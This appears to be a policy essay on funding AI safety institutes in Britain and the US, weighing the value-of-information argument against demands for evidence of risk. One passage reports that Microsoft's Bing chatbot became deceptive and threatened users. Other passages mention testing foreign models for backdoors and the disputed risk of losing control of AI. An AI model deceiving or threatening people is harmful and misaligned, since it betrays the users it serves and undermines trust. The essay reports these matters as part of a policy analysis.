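# Funding governments to measure frontier AI: does the value of information replace proof of risk?

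## What AI safety institutes are and what they cost

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Britain founded the first in November 2023, and the United States announced one the same month. A year later, ten such bodies belonged to an international network.

Governments set up these institutes while experts disagreed about how dangerous AI was or would become. Some feared that humanity could lose control of advanced systems, and others regarded that fear as speculation. Advocates of the institutes often tried to avoid this dispute by arguing that a state needs its own information and technical expertise about AI, whatever the level of risk. This argument, the information rationale, has an appeal for a finance ministry, which could then pay for testing without first deciding who is right about the danger.

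### Testing a model, and paying to know

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model at the frontier in 2023 is unremarkable by the end of 2026. A single general-purpose model may write software, explain a chemistry paper and draft a letter. Its makers do not design each of these abilities separately, and they often learn what it can do only by trying it.

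An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be prevented from doing. No single test is enough, so the staff of the British institute combine several kinds. *Our First Year*, an account by Ilott, then the institute's director, and Leung, its chief technology officer, describes automated benchmarks that ask a model hundreds of questions to gauge its abilities quickly. Specialists in a particular threat also do red-teaming, which means examining the model at length through realistic scenarios. The most laborious kind is the human uplift study, which resembles a randomized drug trial. Novices or students attempt a potentially harmful task with the help of AI, and researchers measure how much the help improves their performance.

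In one study, researchers at the AI Security Institute, as the British body is now named, compared the cyberattack skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A minister can use this gap to estimate roughly how long after a hacking skill appears in a model whose maker can restrict it, the skill will be available to anyone with the hardware. The gap does not measure how many people will use the skill or how much damage they will do.

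Producing such a number takes state capacity, meaning a government's ability to carry out a task with its own staff, skills, equipment and legal powers. Governments were short of this capacity for AI in 2023. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading AI companies, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also require secret knowledge that only governments hold, for instance about weapons. The British institute now has more than 100 technical staff, according to the AI Security Institute's *About*, and recruits them at salaries below private-sector levels.

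Information of this kind can be worth paying for, as a house survey shows. Suppose a house buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that the roof has a hidden fault costing £20,000 to repair, and a surveyor offers to check for £600. If the surveyor is reliable and the seller would take £20,000 off the price if the survey found the fault, the survey saves the buyer £2,000 on average (10% of £20,000). That is more than the fee, so the survey is worth buying even though it will find nothing wrong nine times out of ten.

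The 10% in this example is the buyer's prior, the probability they assign to a possibility before getting new information. If the prior were 1%, the survey would save only £200 on average, so £600 would be too much to pay for it. The survey's value depends just as much on whether the buyer can act on the result. A buyer who has already signed the contract, and must pay the full price whatever the surveyor finds, gains nothing from the survey at any prior.

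### Two bodies and their names

The British institute began as a smaller team, the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government created in 2023 and later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November 2023, the month Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, the government turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The 2023 plans had also covered biased outputs, discrimination and effects on democracy.

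Until 2026 the institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). A government reorganization in July of that year moved responsibility for it to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister (*machinery of government changes fact sheet*). That November, the institute's directors wrote directly to the Prime Minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The institute has remained one organization throughout, so "the UK institute" can refer to it at any date.

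The American counterpart has had three names. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. According to EA Crux Project's online reference entry *US AI Safety Institute*, it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, under the Trump administration. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This last change has little to do with the center's work, since an executive order directs the whole executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. This report uses "the US center" for all three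 names.

### What the bodies may do

Neither body can stop a company from releasing a model. The UK institute is not a regulator. The UK government said at the start that the institute's evaluations would not designate any system as "safe" and that it would hold no responsibility for release decisions. Ilott and Leung repeated a year later that the tests are not "government safety certificates", and added that the institute cannot publish all of the results because many contain sensitive material. The institute gives people in government and the companies a basis for deciding whether to act.

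The institute also depends on the companies' goodwill for access to their models. Britain has paid for its staff, skills and equipment but has not yet given it legal powers. Ilott and Leung wrote in late 2024 that the government planned to define the institute's position in an act of Parliament. Two years later, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out, it still could not legally make a company share a model.

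The US center works on similar terms. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and helping to write guidelines and voluntary standards. It also assesses foreign adversaries' systems, for example for hidden backdoors. NIST tells the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. This brief is narrower than the British one of 2023, which covered risks whose existence the British government described as contentious.

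ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares AI testing with car safety testing, in which the US road safety agency crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, publishes the data and then prescribes national standards. The AI bodies in both countries run tests but do not prescribe binding standards, and they may not publish the results. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the US center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, that members of Congress had been asking why since August, and that the center had no permanent leader. The center still issues guidance, and NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on its draft practices for measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News' *White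 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

### The money

The British government announced an initial £100 million for the Taskforce in April 2023. The clearest figures for later years are in the department's research budget plans (DSIT, 2025), which gave the UK institute £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. DSIT described the lower sum as enough to maintain current operations. A further £120 million followed in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the US center in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A bill then before Congress would authorize twice as much a year.

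| Body | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Taskforce (UK) | initial funding, announced April 2023 | £100 million |
| UK institute | 2025/26 | £66 million |
| UK institute | each year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, as planned in October 2025 | £60 million |
| UK institute | addition announced October 24, 2026 | £120 million |
| US center | fiscal 2026 | up to $10 million |

If the UK institute spent the extra £120 million evenly over the four years of the plan, its budget would average £90 million a year. Even without the extra money, the planned £60 million a year is about $80 million, eight times the US center's funding, at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converts £120 million into $161 million. The UK institute also has resources outside its budget, because its staff have priority access to public computing facilities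 in which the state is investing more than £1.5 billion.

These amounts are small by the standards of public spending. The planned £60 million a year is a little under £1 for each person in Britain, and the four-year total is about 0.4% of DSIT's research budget for the same period. In 2026/27, DSIT allots £131 million to the National Measurement System, the laboratories that maintain the country's standards for measuring quantities such as time, mass and length. The Met Office, the national weather service, gets £327 million that year, more than five times the institute's planned annual funding.

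The timing of the British decisions suggests that beliefs about the danger may still have influenced funding. In October 2025 the government planned a flat budget, slightly below that of the year before. It added the extra £120 million a year later, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing and public concern had grown. If the case for the institute did not depend on the level of risk at all, news of danger should have made little difference to its budget. However, the timing does not establish why ministers acted, and the increase may simply reflect the higher cost of testing more capable models.

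The Met Office is also a useful comparison because, like an AI safety institute, it provides the state with information rather than protection. Forecasters don't have to prove that next winter will be severe before they can order a supercomputer, and advocates of AI testing can fairly ask why their own field should face a harder demand. One answer is that storms have a long record, so everyone who votes on the Met Office's budget has roughly the same prior about bad weather and they don't need to discuss it. AI-assisted cyberattacks are beginning to build a similar record. But there is no record of a permanent loss of human control over advanced systems, which the UK government listed in 2023 among the concerns of some experts, and the people who must approve the money hold very different priors about it.

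Can a government justify this spending without showing that the risks are real? The house buyer could justify hiring a surveyor without proof that the roof was faulty, as long as the chance of a fault was not too small and the buyer was free to act on the surveyor's findings.

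## How governments and advocates stated the argument

The argument that governments should pay for information about AI predates the institutes. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments build their own capacity to measure AI systems. Jess Whittlestone worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark at Anthropic, an AI company he had co-founded. Despite these affiliations, they based almost none of their argument on the risk of catastrophe.

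### The proposal of 2021

Whittlestone and Clark began with cases where officials found out late that companies had spread facial recognition, tools for faking video, and recommendation systems that could radicalize their users. Governments mostly learned about AI by calling in experts when a problem arose, which Whittlestone and Clark thought too slow and haphazard. They compared AI with inflation and road traffic, which governments measure constantly because they need the data to manage an economy or plan a road. Much of the information needed for similar statistics on AI was already public, in research papers and test scores, but governments were not collecting it systematically.

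Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to measure both the AI systems already in use and the abilities that researchers were still developing. Their model for measuring systems in use was the auditing of facial recognition. In 2018 the academic project Gender Shades found that commercial products performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. NIST, the US measurement agency, then tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems in 2019 and found significant demographic disparities. Whittlestone and Clark proposed turning such occasional audits into a continuous record. To follow new abilities, officials would count research papers, track scores on standard tests and estimate how much computing power went into training.

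Most of the benefits Whittlestone and Clark listed would exist even if AI never threatened anyone's life. A government could check whether products obey the law, or publish rankings like the Energy Star labels on efficient appliances. It could compare its research base with other countries' and move grants toward fields that were advancing quickly with little money. Early warning was one of the six uses they listed, and it covered opportunities as well as threats. They thought the indirect benefits might be even larger, because through this work the government would gain staff who understood the technology and could advise other departments.

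Under the proposal, governments would examine what was already on the market and would not ask companies for more information than an ordinary customer gets. The institutes that followed sought much more access, since they set out to test models before release.

Whittlestone and Clark thanked Matt Clifford, among others, for discussion and comments on drafts. By September 2023 Clifford was the prime minister's representative for the AI Safety Summit and vice-chair of the advisory board of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which preceded the British institute. So at least one person near the center of the British effort knew the argument early.

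### Britain in 2023

UK ministers first announced the Taskforce's £100 million as money to help the country adopt the next generation of safe AI, as they recalled in a statement to Parliament in September 2023. That month they added "Frontier" to its name to acknowledge its role in evaluating risk. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023), its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, gave "potentially significant frontier risks" as the reason for the new name.

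Hogarth's reports contain the plainest case for state capacity. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department had about 1,500 civil servants, only one of whom was a frontier AI researcher, with three years of experience. A month earlier, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had said that nobody in government could get AI right. Hogarth replied that this had to change if society was to cope with the pace of progress, and began hiring. Hogarth measured success by the team's combined years of experience in frontier AI research. The total reached 50 after 11 weeks and 150 by the end of October, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce's *Second progress report* (2023), and 168 by January. This is a reasonable way to track whether a government is acquiring expertise, but it does not show whether the team completed any tests or whether ministers learned anything from the experts.

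Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, made the political case in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* on October 26, 2023. He said that the only people testing AI for safety were the companies building it, that they did not always understand what their models could become capable of, and that they were racing each other. He argued that the state should not rely on them "marking their own homework", a phrase Hogarth had used the month before. Sunak rejected early regulation, asking how a government could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand", and said Britain would "instead" build the ability to evaluate models within government. Some critics have since charged that the real function of this testing was to delay legislation.

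In the same speech, though, Sunak quoted a statement by hundreds of AI experts that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He told listeners not to lose sleep over it and conceded that some experts thought it would never happen. But he said that "however uncertain and unlikely these risks are", the consequences would be so serious that leaders had a duty to act. Unlike the argument about homework, this reasoning weighs a small probability against an enormous loss. It therefore depends on the probability being high enough to matter, and Sunak did not say how high it was.

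A week later the government published the institute's founding paper, with a foreword by Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary. Donelan wrote that some risks of AI were already harming people, and that the existence of others was "more contentious and polarising". Ministers rarely launch a public body partly to deal with dangers that may not exist, and Donelan justified doing so by quoting the mathematician I. J. Good: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." Good, who also proved a theorem on why free evidence is worth having, wrote that line in a 1965 paper on machines more intelligent than any human. The sentences just before it are about whether people could control such a machine, which is one of the disputed risks.

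The institute's mission was more neutral: to "minimise surprise" to Britain and the rest of the world from sudden progress in AI. A skeptic and a pessimist could both support this, because finding that a model lacks a feared ability reduces surprise just as well as finding that it has one. The UK government also promised to move the discussion from the speculative toward the empirical, and wrote that governments could make effective AI policy only if they understood the technology better than they did. It is doubtful that all effective policy requires this, because some rules, such as a duty to report serious accidents, need little technical knowledge and would themselves produce information.

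In places, the government's founding paper took a position on risk, stating that advanced AI posed "significant risks" and that people's ability to build powerful systems had outrun their ability to make them safe. For details of the risks, it referred readers to the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper whose subtitle mentions the need for further research. Although the government had asserted the risks in its founding paper, the discussion paper opens with a notice that it does not represent the government's policy position.

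The founding paper also made a funding promise that later accounts tend to leave out. The government would maintain the Taskforce's 2024/25 funding level every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute demonstrated "the continued requirement" for it. Ministers had not required proof of danger before funding the institute, but they reserved the right to ask it later to show that the money was still needed, without explaining what evidence would be enough.

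The British statement closest to a pure information rationale is Donelan's (2023) letter to the chair of a House of Lords committee, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*. Donelan sent it with the founding paper, on the day that paper appeared, to explain the institute. Donelan wrote that developers' own safety research followed no common standard, and that only governments could run tests that touched on national security, partly because private testers might get into legal trouble. Donelan also argued that governments had to understand AI better before they could make good policy for it. The letter contains no estimate of how serious the danger is, and a reader who thought the danger small could accept nearly all of it.

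People who disagreed about the danger supported the institute. In *Third progress report*, Hogarth (2024) quoted an endorsement from Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and critic of predictions of doom, who hoped the institute would bring "hard data" to a field full of "wild speculations". Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award jointly with LeCun and took the extreme risks seriously, sat on the institute's advisory board. Each could expect the tests to prove the other wrong. But the institute's predecessor had not always been neutral. Before the 2023 summit, Hogarth wrote in the second report that the team's demonstrations there were meant to "raise awareness of frontier AI risk and the need for coordinated action". That is a campaigner's aim and differs from the data gathering LeCun had endorsed.

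### Measurement in Washington

American advocates put more emphasis on measurement for its own sake. In *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (April 2023), Anthropic asked Congress to give NIST $15 million more than the year before for its work on AI. The company argued that "It's hard to manage what you can't measure" and contrasted its modest idea with calls for new regulators or a pause in AI development. Clark told VentureBeat, in *As AI risk grows, Anthropic calls for NIST funding boost*, "Here's a thing we could do today that doesn't require anything too wild".

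Anthropic and Sunak both held that a government should measure AI before regulating it, but Anthropic presented measurement as a step toward regulation, while Sunak presented it as a reason not to hurry. Their shared premise does not settle which of them was right. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it sells the kind of system that NIST would measure. The benefits it listed included greater public trust and a market for certification.

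When officials cited the gap in knowledge in public statements, they usually also warned of AI's dangers. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, set out the US center's strategy in May 2024. The center was to solve problems including the lack of standard metrics for frontier AI and immature testing methods. In the same release, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, Raimondo spoke of "the very real dangers of AI".

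Congress provided a clearer example in September 2024, when the House science committee took up the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*, a bill to give the US center a basis in law. Its first listed purpose was to advance "measurement science". The committee's debate, which Hendrix (2024) transcribed in *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*, shows that the bill's supporters read that phrase differently. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, wanted the United States to remain the world leader in setting standards for testing AI. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, also backed the bill, but she pointed to hazards that AI was already creating on the roads and to longer-term risks to the economy and national security, and said that the science needed to measure them was in its infancy.

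The members disagreed about how much to spend. The bill authorized $10 million. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, proposed an amendment because she considered this too little, noting that Britain had put more than $100 million into its institute and Canada had pledged $50 million. Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman, answered that $10 million matched the previous appropriation and was double what NIST had spent on all its AI work that year. Stevens withdrew the amendment. Neither tried to estimate what the information would be worth. Legislators cannot work out how much to spend just from the claim that government needs to measure AI, so the members compared the figure with other budgets.

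Five weeks later, more than 60 companies and organizations urged Congress to pass legislation of this kind. Their letter, from the technology trade association ITI and the advocacy group ARI (2024), uses the word "risk" once, for the risk of "letting other countries write the rules". The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta, the arms maker Lockheed Martin, the National Retail Federation and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the organization behind the extinction statement that Sunak had quoted. A letter about extinction could hardly have attracted such a wide coalition.

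The bill, which did not become law, would have barred government agencies from using what a company shared with the center to regulate that company. Such a clause makes companies more willing to share information, but it also rules out one of the main uses a government might have for that information. Congress could still have drawn on the center's general findings when writing new laws.

The Trump administration, which took over the US center in January 2025, disliked the language of safety. When it renamed the center that June, Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, complained in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". Yet the U.S. Department of Commerce kept the voluntary agreements and the evaluations, and also told the center to guard American companies against burdensome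 foreign regulation. The full title of the 2024 bill had referred to evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. Its successor, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), also drops those words from its full title, which refers to evaluating "artificial intelligence systems". The committee approved it by 29 votes to 0.

A government that rejected its predecessor's view of AI safety still wanted to know what the models could do. This is the best evidence that the information rationale is somewhat persuasive on its own, although the government also kept a list of dangers for the center to focus on.

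### The argument as numbered premises

None of these advocates set the argument out step by step, but most of them relied on some version of the following:

1. The government knows too little about frontier AI. (Mostly a matter of fact.)
2. Its ignorance is costly. (A belief about what is at stake.)
3. Companies cannot be the only source of the missing knowledge. (Fact, with a belief about the stakes behind it.)
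4. The capacity to get that knowledge takes time to build. (Fact, with a belief about how soon the state will need it.)
5. The cost of building it is small. (Fact about the sum, belief about what the sum buys.)
6. So the government should fund it now.

Hogarth's count of one researcher is good evidence of the government's ignorance, but perhaps not as good as it sounds, because it covered only one department. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) notes that governments with institutes often have other units with advanced technical expertise in AI. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, is a likely example, and its director joined the Taskforce's advisory board.

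The argument depends mostly on the claim that ignorance does harm. Whittlestone and Clark gave ordinary examples, such as biased products, badly aimed research grants and laws written in a hurry after a surprise. Someone who expects AI to remain fairly safe can agree that these problems are real and conclude that the state needs a good statistical office for AI, working from public data. That person has much less reason to pay for specialists who test whether an unreleased model would help someone make a chemical weapon. Hiring those specialists is justified only if it seems reasonably likely that a model could give such help. Beliefs about risk therefore affect what kind of body a government builds, as well as whether it builds one.

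The complaint that companies mark their own homework has a similar structure. Developers have commercial reasons to play down problems, and outsiders could not verify their tests in 2023. But companies test their own products all the time without anyone demanding a government laboratory, as when a biscuit maker runs taste trials. Independent checking becomes worth public money when a wrong answer could hurt people who had no say.

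The Taskforce went from three years of combined experience to 50 in 11 weeks, which suggests that a determined government can hire quickly. Equipment, reliable test methods and working relations with companies presumably take longer. That delay is a reason to start today only if governments may need the capacity before it is ready, which depends on how fast one expects AI to advance.

Clark was right that $15 million is not a wild sum for the US government, but it would still be too much to pay for information worth $1 million.

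The list also omits the premise that somebody will use the information. In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark warned that a government might set up a measurement body that "doesn't quite connect to the right parts of government" and does not produce what particular decisions require. They proposed starting with small pilot projects, each meeting a need that a policy team had already identified. Britain instead started with a large general-purpose institute and a mission to minimize surprise.

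### How far the argument stood alone

It is fair to say that the value of information replaced proof of risk in these arguments, but not belief in risk. No government or advocate in these documents offered to prove that frontier AI would cause a disaster, and Sunak and Donelan admitted that experts disagreed. In Britain, however, appeals to the value of information appeared alongside claims of risk from the summer of 2023, often in the same speech or paper, and the government never asked for the institute's budget on the grounds of ignorance alone.

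Ministers promised the first £100 million before they presented the Taskforce as an evaluator of frontier risk, so fear was evidently not necessary to get Treasury money for AI. But that money was for adopting AI as well as understanding it. When the government created the institute in November 2023, it gave the institute the safety research and testing and left the work on public-sector uses with the department.

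The American letter of October 2024 shows that the argument need not depend on danger, if ignorance does some other harm. In the letter, that harm was losing influence over international standards. This is a good reason to send capable engineers to standards meetings, but a weaker one to test unreleased models for dangerous abilities. The signatories asked for such testing anyway, and those who worried about catastrophe had their own reasons for wanting it.

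*The Closing Window* (2026) explicitly starts from the premise that governments may have to restrain AI development, and need to know when to do so before anyone builds a catastrophically dangerous system. It therefore calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and for legal protection for whistleblowers. On that premise, voluntary access is inadequate because a company could withhold alarming findings. By contrast, advocates who left the danger unstated won wider support, but the resulting bodies need companies' permission to examine their systems.

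## What critics mean when they ask for evidence

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most advanced AI models to write and follow safety commitments. Newsom wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes that phrase as typical of a wider movement. The newsletter Transformer noted that Newsom also said the state could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public. These statements can both be sensible because people in this debate use "evidence" to mean different things.

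Some critics want evidence that a harm has already happened. Others want evidence that one is likely enough to matter. A critic may also accept that the danger is real and ask for evidence that the proposed program would help.

A policy can meet one of these demands and fail another. No asteroid has destroyed a city in recorded history, so a government that required evidence of past harm would never pay for telescopes to look for one. But astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids strike, and the telescopes find them. Scams that use cloned voices already happen and will continue, but mailing every household a leaflet about them may not save anyone money.

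### Who has asked for what

Martin Casado of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whom Casper and colleagues also quote, wanted no new rules until people understood the marginal risk of AI, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. He was asking about the likelihood of harm, whereas Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford center on geopolitics, asked for evidence of past harm. Helberg called action on AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem" because he had seen no massive evidence of discrimination. There was some evidence, such as the disparities NIST had measured in facial recognition, though a disparity in a test doesn't show that anyone was wrongly arrested or refused a job.

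In December 2023, a month after the Biden administration announced the US center, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House science committee wrote to NIST with a different worry, about the quality of AI safety research. They complained that the field was often self-referential, and that its researchers disagreed about basic definitions and had not revised their findings in response to specialists' criticism. As evidence that the program would work, they wanted NIST to hold anyone it funded to the standards of other federal science and to explain how it would choose recipients.

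The signatories did not want to close the center. Ten weeks later three of them, Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Zoe Lofgren, asked for an extra $10 million for it, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, 2024). Part of the money would pay for experts in red-teaming and capability evaluation. Obernolte has since drafted a bill with Lori Trahan that would give the center $100 million a year, ten times the most it could receive in fiscal 2026, according to *The best AI bill yet may not get far* (Transformer).

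Lofgren also signed a 2024 letter to Newsom opposing SB 1047 on the ground that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" on the scale the bill was meant to prevent. She wanted evidence of past harm before California put duties on companies, but did not require it for federal testing. These positions are consistent if the standard of evidence depends on what the government proposes to do. A duty can be costly to companies even if the danger doesn't exist, whereas if a government laboratory tests for a danger and finds none, the main loss is the laboratory's budget.

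### The demand at its strongest

Evidence of past harm is a poor requirement for the worst risks, because policy aims to prevent them. The more serious demand is for evidence of how likely those risks are. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this demand in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology.

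The critics start from the political principle that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If officials restrict AI because a forecaster puts the chance of human extinction at 10%, the forecaster must be able to explain that figure to the officials, and they must be able to explain it to the people the restrictions burden.

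Narayanan and Kapoor see only a few ways to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes by similar drivers, but nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction by AI. Without such a record, a reliable theory can sometimes support an estimate. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid causing a global catastrophe, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from how the frequency of impacts varies with asteroid size. This works because asteroids are a purely physical system. The unknowns in AI concern technical progress and how people will govern it, and nobody has a comparable model of those.

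That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a tournament held in late 2022, AI experts and skilled forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The AI experts' median estimate was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The forecasters' median was 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor show that a forecaster's record is almost no guide to how well they predict rare events, which makes it a poor basis for a government to decide whom to trust. If one forecaster always gives the true probability and another does the same but never goes below 1%, the second could overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. Yet if they answered different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take around a hundred million questions for the better forecaster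 to come out reliably ahead on a standard measure of accuracy. The two differ only on the 1% of questions where the true probability is below 1%, and the penalty for the error on those is about 0.01. Their average scores therefore differ by about 0.01 × 0.01, or one part in ten thousand, which luck easily hides. Giving both forecasters the same questions would remove much of the luck and cut the number to roughly 100,000, still more than anyone is likely to answer.

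This is a strong argument against basing a licensing law on someone's estimate of the probability of doom. It also counts against Rishi Sunak's argument that leaders must act even on unlikely AI risks. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty makes any probability decisive, however small.

The argument does not show that the risk is small. A reader replied under the essay that if the forecasts are unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. They answer that the burden falls on whoever wants to limit freedom, but that is a political view and not evidence of how dangerous AI is.

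This argument also does little to weaken the case for the institutes. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible", which is close to what the institutes' advocates claim for them. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they explain when the standard of evidence should rise. A policy needs more justification if it restricts people before any harm has appeared, burdens companies for what malicious users might do, or bypasses the normal process of government. They place voluntary testing before release low on this scale. The UK institute and the US center both depend on companies' consent, so an objection based on freedom hardly applies to them. But taxpayers have to pay for them and can still ask whether the money is well spent.

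In September 2024, Narayanan and 16 other researchers set out a more general standard. They wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks should be strong. They did not define "highly committal", but a ban on releasing certain models would presumably qualify, while paying some civil servants to test them would not.

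Like Casado, they wanted researchers to study marginal risk. A chatbot that explains how to culture a dangerous bacterium adds little danger if a search engine would have found the same page. Uplift studies like the UK institute's can check this, as long as the novices without the chatbot can use the internet. So this demand for evidence is also a reason to fund such studies.

### The reply from Casper and colleagues

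Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence, but they object to a standard so high that governments fail to collect any. They also give several reasons to think the existing evidence is incomplete.

Companies hold much of the evidence. After Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, users found that it sometimes became deceptive and threatened them. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so outside researchers could not learn from the failure. Other effects are difficult to study in a laboratory because people will use AI in settings that the tests do not reproduce.

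A good record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986, and those successes had encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings. The example supports acting on a specific technical warning despite a good record, but it is less useful for deciding what to do about a fear that nobody can yet explain in technical terms.

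A government can have evidence about a danger before anyone gets hurt, and people on several sides now accept this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modeling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence for policy, along with observed harms.

Casper and colleagues then argue that a lack of evidence can be a reason to regulate, depending on the kind of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their AI systems, much as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process regulation limits how developers go about their work, and Casper and colleagues compare it to requiring nutrition labels on food. A government that doesn't know whether an ingredient is harmful has some reason to put off banning it, but the same uncertainty is a reason to require the label now.

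They list 15 goals for evidence-seeking policy, which aims first to produce the evidence that later policy needs. The first is to have public institutes that research risks and evaluate systems. Most of the others are duties for developers, such as registering frontier models with the government, reporting their own risk assessments, having outsiders carry out further ones, documenting their computing power and reporting serious incidents. The goals also include letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors and protecting whistleblowers by law.

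By their count in February 2025, Britain had met one of the 15 goals, by founding its institute, while the European Union had at least partly met 14. This is awkward for anyone who defends the UK institute purely as a way to reduce ignorance, because a reporting law also does that and costs the Treasury less than a laboratory. Britain probably chose the laboratory first partly because reporting laws burden companies, and ministers who impose burdens have to say what danger justifies them.

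Casper and colleagues call all 15 goals "fully risk-agnostic", meaning that a government could adopt them without any view of the danger. Their defense of registration is not quite risk-agnostic, however. They argue that its main drawback is some unnecessary paperwork, which is negligible compared with the many societal-scale risks that researchers have cataloged. Someone who thought most of those risks were imaginary would not find the comparison persuasive. The argument therefore requires some belief in the risks, though a fairly weak one is enough because the paperwork is a small burden.

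### Tobacco, fossil fuels and ozone

The tobacco and fossil fuel industries spent decades calling for more research in order to delay regulation, and Casper and colleagues see the same pattern forming around AI. They print three quotations without naming the speakers and invite readers to guess who said what. One is from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another is from Lofgren and her colleagues on SB 1047, and the third is from Fred Singer, who argued against climate action in 1990. The quotations do sound alike, but sometimes the evidence for a danger really is weak, and a person who truthfully says so will sound much like a person who is stalling.

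The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men, so anyone who asked for more proof in 1965 was disputing deaths that doctors had already documented. Refusing to accept that AI helps scammers today is similar. There is no such record for the loss of human control over AI, so the tobacco case has little bearing on that risk.

Climate change and the ozone layer are closer parallels, because scientists predicted damage before they detected it. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway on this point. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases in spray cans could destroy ozone, and the United States banned most such uses in 1978, seven years before researchers reported the hole over Antarctica. The government was right not to wait for the harm to appear, but it did have good evidence that harm was likely, since chemists could test the reactions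 in a laboratory and measure the gases in the air.

Some AI risks come close to meeting this standard. Testers can directly observe whether a model can break into a computer network, and criminals' motives for doing so are well understood. For loss of control, however, researchers have no agreed theory for converting a test result into a probability, which is the gap Narayanan and Kapoor identified.

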